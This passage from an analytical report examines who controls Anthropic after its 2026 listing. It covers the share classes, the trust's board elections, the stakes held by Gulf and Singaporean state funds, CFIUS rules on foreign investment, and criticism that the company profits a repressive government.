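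### Votes and board seats

In its October 2026 registration statement, Anthropic described five classes of shares. Three of them carry no claim on the company's profits and exist only to assign power.

| Class | Holder | General shareholder votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Founders, investors and the public | One per share, 49.9 percent in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
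| F (one share) | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None, but it elects most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that general votes decide shareholder resolutions and elect three of the seven directors. The founders' single Class F share is enough to win any of these votes, and issuing more Class A shares does not dilute it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports the filing's warning that Class A holders generally cannot change the result of a shareholder vote. Two people cited in The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* said the extra votes were intended to help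 insulate the founders from outside shareholder pressure.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four directors. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they choose new trustees themselves, so no shareholder can buy or vote its way into the trust. The four current trustees are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The trust's power is to choose the people who oversee management. It does not manage the company or set its strategy itself (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

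MGX probably owns about 2 percent of Anthropic. Class A makes up roughly two-thirds of all shares, since Amazon and Google hold 28 percent of the company in Class N and Anthropic's own charitable fund holds about 5 percent more. If all of MGX's shares are Class A, it has about 3 percent of the Class A votes and 1.5 percent of the general vote. Each co-founder personally owns about 240 million Class A shares, compared with the 277 million shares MGX probably holds. The shares that ATIC bought from FTX reportedly had no votes in 2024, and it is unclear whether they have any now.

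An outsider's vote would count for more if the founders disagreed or left. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears if fewer than three founders remain in the founders' company for 90 days. In either case, MGX's portion of the general vote would double to about 3 percent, far too little to elect a director. Even a fund that bought most of the Class A stock could win only three seats. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, but a Gulf fund holds neither group's special shares.

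Outside shareholders keep some legal rights. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Delaware law lets anyone who holds at least $2 million of such a company's listed stock sue to enforce that duty. MGX easily qualifies, but so do many other investors, and a lawsuit is poorly suited to applying pressure quietly because it is public.

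Gulf funds had little more power before the listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that investors with voting preferred shares, the kind companies usually sell in funding rounds, together elected one director. That director was Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital. Common shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and the trust controlled the other four seats. None of the directors came from a Gulf fund.

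All of this protects Anthropic from being outvoted, but it does not protect the company from its founders' choices. A fund that wanted a data center in Abu Dhabi would have to persuade the founders and the board. If they agreed, other shareholders could not vote the plan down.

### Private information

Private companies often give their larger investors information that they don't give the public. An investors' rights agreement typically entitles major investors to financial statements and budgets, and sometimes lets one of them send an observer to board meetings. The observer cannot vote but hears the discussion and usually sees the board papers.

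*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic kept its own agreement confidential until October 2026, when it filed the document with its registration statement. It is unclear whether MGX, QIA or Mubadala ever had an observer or any access to technical information. MGX very probably saw detailed financial information before it co-led the February 2026 round, because lead investors normally study a company closely and negotiate the terms.

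The listing has reduced shareholders' private access to information about the company. Investors' information rights usually end when a company goes public and starts to publish quarterly accounts. US securities rules also bar a listed company from giving important information to favored shareholders unless they agree to keep it confidential.

MGX's investments in OpenAI and xAI create a conflict of interest. At a board meeting in October 2026, MGX's directors noted strong revenue growth at both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Varghese. If they had also known Anthropic's spending plans or release dates, sharing them could have helped OpenAI, but it would have damaged MGX's own investment in Anthropic. Such conflicts are common in this industry. Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, bought Anthropic stock in November.

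G42 is a more serious concern than OpenAI. NVCA (2026), a model contract from the National Venture Capital Association, notes that most large funds expect an exemption from its restrictions on competitors, but advises caution with "strategic investors that may in fact compete". MGX is partly a large fund, but G42, which helped found it and shares its chairman, develops AI itself and could use Anthropic's technical secrets. There is no evidence that G42 has obtained any through MGX, and revenue figures would not help it build a model. The danger depends on whether MGX ever had technical information, which also matters to American reviewers.

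### Review by the US government

A 2018 law allowed CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments, to examine some minority stakes as well as takeovers. For a minority stake to qualify, the American company must deal in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, as Anthropic very probably does, and the investor must gain particular rights. NVCA (2025), a model investors' rights agreement, lists control of the company, access to "material non-public technical information", and a seat or observer on the board. The law also includes involvement in important decisions about the technology or data, other than by voting shares. Ordinary financial accounts do not count as technical information.

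A foreign state can therefore buy billions of dollars of stock without giving CFIUS grounds for a review, as long as it gets none of these rights. Contracts define these rights partly so that companies can withhold them from foreign investors.

Most filings with CFIUS are voluntary, but a state-backed buyer must file at least 30 days before closing if it is acquiring at least 25 percent of the votes in a sensitive company and a foreign government owns at least 49 percent of the buyer. No Gulf fund has close to 25 percent of Anthropic's votes. Filing can also be mandatory when the company makes technology that it would need a license to export to the buyer, but generally only if the buyer also gets control or one of the other listed rights.

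No review of the Gulf purchases has become public, but this is weak evidence that none took place, because the law requires CFIUS to keep filings confidential. The timing of ATIC's purchase is stronger evidence, because it closed 17 days after signing and CFIUS has up to 30 days to assess even a short filing. ATIC probably did not need to file, since its stake was non-voting and under 3 percent.

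CFIUS looks for rights that an investor has acquired. Its rules were not designed to catch soft power, which requires only that a company want the investor's money.

### Soft power since the memo

In his 2025 memo, Amodei said Anthropic should resist soft power by refusing if Gulf investors asked for more than shares. Anthropic's visible conduct so far is consistent with that.

Anthropic has put its large new computing projects in the United States. In August 2026 it agreed to spend $45 billion over six years on capacity at a West Virginia campus, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (2026). Anthropic has no known data center in the Gulf. Abu Dhabi's 5-gigawatt campus is going ahead anyway, and OpenAI is among the foreign partners in Gulf projects, according to الاقتصادية's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026).

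Anthropic has continued to argue for chip restrictions on Chinese companies. This is a poor test of its independence from Gulf investors, because they have less reason to mind restrictions on China than restrictions on themselves. Its position on chip exports to the Gulf would be a better test, but is less clear.

Anthropic seems to have Gulf customers. The Intercept found in public internet records that G42 and MGX had both set up their systems so that staff could use Anthropic's tools. The records do not show how many people use Claude there, or for what. These accounts are consistent with the memo, which supported sales in the region as long as Anthropic enforced its usage policy. Enforcement would be harder if G42 broke that policy, because Anthropic would have to cut off a customer whose chairman also heads one of its larger investors.

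Anthropic has made no visible concessions to Gulf funds, but that is only moderately reassuring. It may have refused a request, but the funds may never have made one, or Anthropic may have agreed to something in private.

The November listing has made it much easier for Anthropic to refuse a state shareholder. Anthropic had about $131 billion before the listing, according to Mowshowitz, and Zinner reports that it expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales. The total is almost $250 billion, while its contractual commitments due in the year after September 2026 are $70.7 billion. Bloomberg reported orders for nearly seven times the shares on offer, so other buyers could easily have replaced MGX. Anthropic's longer-term commitments come to about $900 billion and it may well need to raise more, but it can now sell shares to the whole market.

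MGX can now also threaten to sell. Its probable 277 million shares equal about a quarter of the 1.127 billion that Anthropic says changed hands in the listing, and selling them quickly would push down the price. Anthropic would dislike that, because it pays employees partly in stock and may want to sell more shares. But MGX would lose money on every share it sold cheaply, and the loss might not be its alone. *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026) reports that Abu Dhabi relied on outside investors for the first time in MGX's AI fund. If the Anthropic shares are in that fund, those investors would object to losing money for Abu Dhabi's political aims.

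Anthropic's suppliers have far more leverage over it than its Gulf shareholders do. The contracts filed with the registration statement include five financing agreements, all with Amazon Web Services, Broadcom or Google. Broadcom has committed up to $42 billion in credit to cover Anthropic's rent on chips, and Google can tie some of its funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo. Zinner cautions that holding such rights doesn't prove a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. Still, a Gulf fund would gain more influence by financing Anthropic's computing capacity or leasing capacity to it than by buying more shares. MGX and its partners already own Aligned Data Centers, so a lease between Aligned and Anthropic would deserve more scrutiny than another share purchase.

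### The Intercept's criticism

In June 2026 The Intercept accused Anthropic of a double standard on authoritarianism. A policy paper Anthropic published in May said that "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment". It described how the Chinese government uses AI to censor speech and repress dissidents, but did not mention that MGX, an arm of the Abu Dhabi government, had invested in Anthropic in February. Anthropic declined to comment.

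The article focused on MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who is the UAE's national security adviser and also chairs G42. In 2019 the *New York Times* reported that the Emirati government was spying on people through a messaging app called ToTok. The following year, Bill Marczak, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, linked the app to Tahnoon and G42. A former G42 engineer later told WIRED that AI had analyzed all of the app's voice, video and text chats for anything the government considered suspicious. G42 declined to comment to The Intercept.

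These reports are a good reason to worry about how Tahnoon would use a powerful AI model, but owning shares does not give him access to one. To have Claude read intercepted messages, G42 would have to be a customer or steal the model. G42's record is therefore more relevant to whether Anthropic should sell to it, and how closely Anthropic should watch what it does, than to who owns the shares.

The policy paper doesn't mention that an authoritarian government owned part of Anthropic, but this is also weak evidence that MGX affects what Anthropic publishes. The paper was mainly about China, and in January 2026, a month before MGX co-led a funding round, Amodei publicly listed large data centers in non-democratic countries as a danger. Still, the paper advised governments on how to keep AI out of authoritarian hands, so readers could reasonably expect it to mention the ownership.

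The Intercept thought the UAE's influence was probably limited because MGX had bought in relatively late, at the February and May rounds, so its stake was likely to be small. But a late investor can get a large stake by spending enough. Investors in the February round together bought nearly 8 percent of Anthropic. MGX already owned shares by then, according to Varghese, and the article leaves out ATIC's purchase from FTX. The stake is modest, at about 2 percent, but MGX's influence is limited mainly because Anthropic gives outside shareholders so little power.

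### Enriching a repressive state

Defenders of the investment can reply that MGX has a small minority stake with little control, and that refusing the money would help rivals get ahead. The stake's size and lack of control are good answers to fears about influence, but they do not address the objection that Anthropic's success enriches a repressive government. The UAE bans political parties, and Freedom House, an American organization that rates political rights and civil liberties, gives it 18 points out of 100, according to The Intercept. Amodei's preference for a "purely financial" investment reduces the risk of influence but does not reduce Abu Dhabi's returns, because nonvoting shares earn as much as voting shares.

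The argument about rivals does apply to the concern that the investment enriches Abu Dhabi. If Anthropic had turned MGX away, MGX would have invested the money elsewhere, perhaps in OpenAI, and might have made a profit there too. Anthropic's choice made Abu Dhabi richer only by the difference between the two profits. That could still be several billion dollars, because Anthropic's shares rose almost fourfold between February and November 2026. But Abu Dhabi's state funds manage well over $1 trillion, and even the whole $20 billion gain is less than 2 percent of that, so it is unlikely to determine how much surveillance the government can afford.

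Some critics would object to an investment of any size because they think a company should not choose a repressive government as a partner. The investment may also help Abu Dhabi's standing abroad. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* that Anthropic's debut came as an Emirati delegation was seeking closer ties with American companies. Holding shares in a company known for its concern about safety makes the emirate look like a respectable partner in AI, and Anthropic's voting rules do not prevent that.

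Anthropic's need for capital was its main defense for accepting Gulf state investment, and that defense was much weaker by the time of the listing. With so many other buyers, Anthropic could have asked its banks not to allocate any shares to MGX and lost almost nothing. But excluding MGX would have been largely symbolic, since it could have bought the same stock on Nasdaq once trading began.

### Singapore's state funds

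Singaporean state investors have also put money into Anthropic. GIC, a sovereign wealth fund, co-led the $65 billion round in May 2026, and Temasek took part, according to GIC (2026).

GIC probably has more potential leverage over Anthropic than MGX does. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* that GIC and the Australian financial group Macquarie are to fund new American data centers that Anthropic will rent. Anthropic could replace a shareholder more easily than a working data center. But the sites are in the United States, so Singapore's government could not seize them, and a lease would limit what GIC could do as a landlord.

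The objection to enriching repressive rulers is much weaker for Singapore than for Abu Dhabi. Freedom House rates Singapore "partly free". Its government restricts protest and speech but holds contested elections, and there are no public reports about GIC's leadership comparable to those about Tahnoon and ToTok. But the concern about a foreign government gaining leverage over Anthropic applies at least as much to GIC as to MGX.
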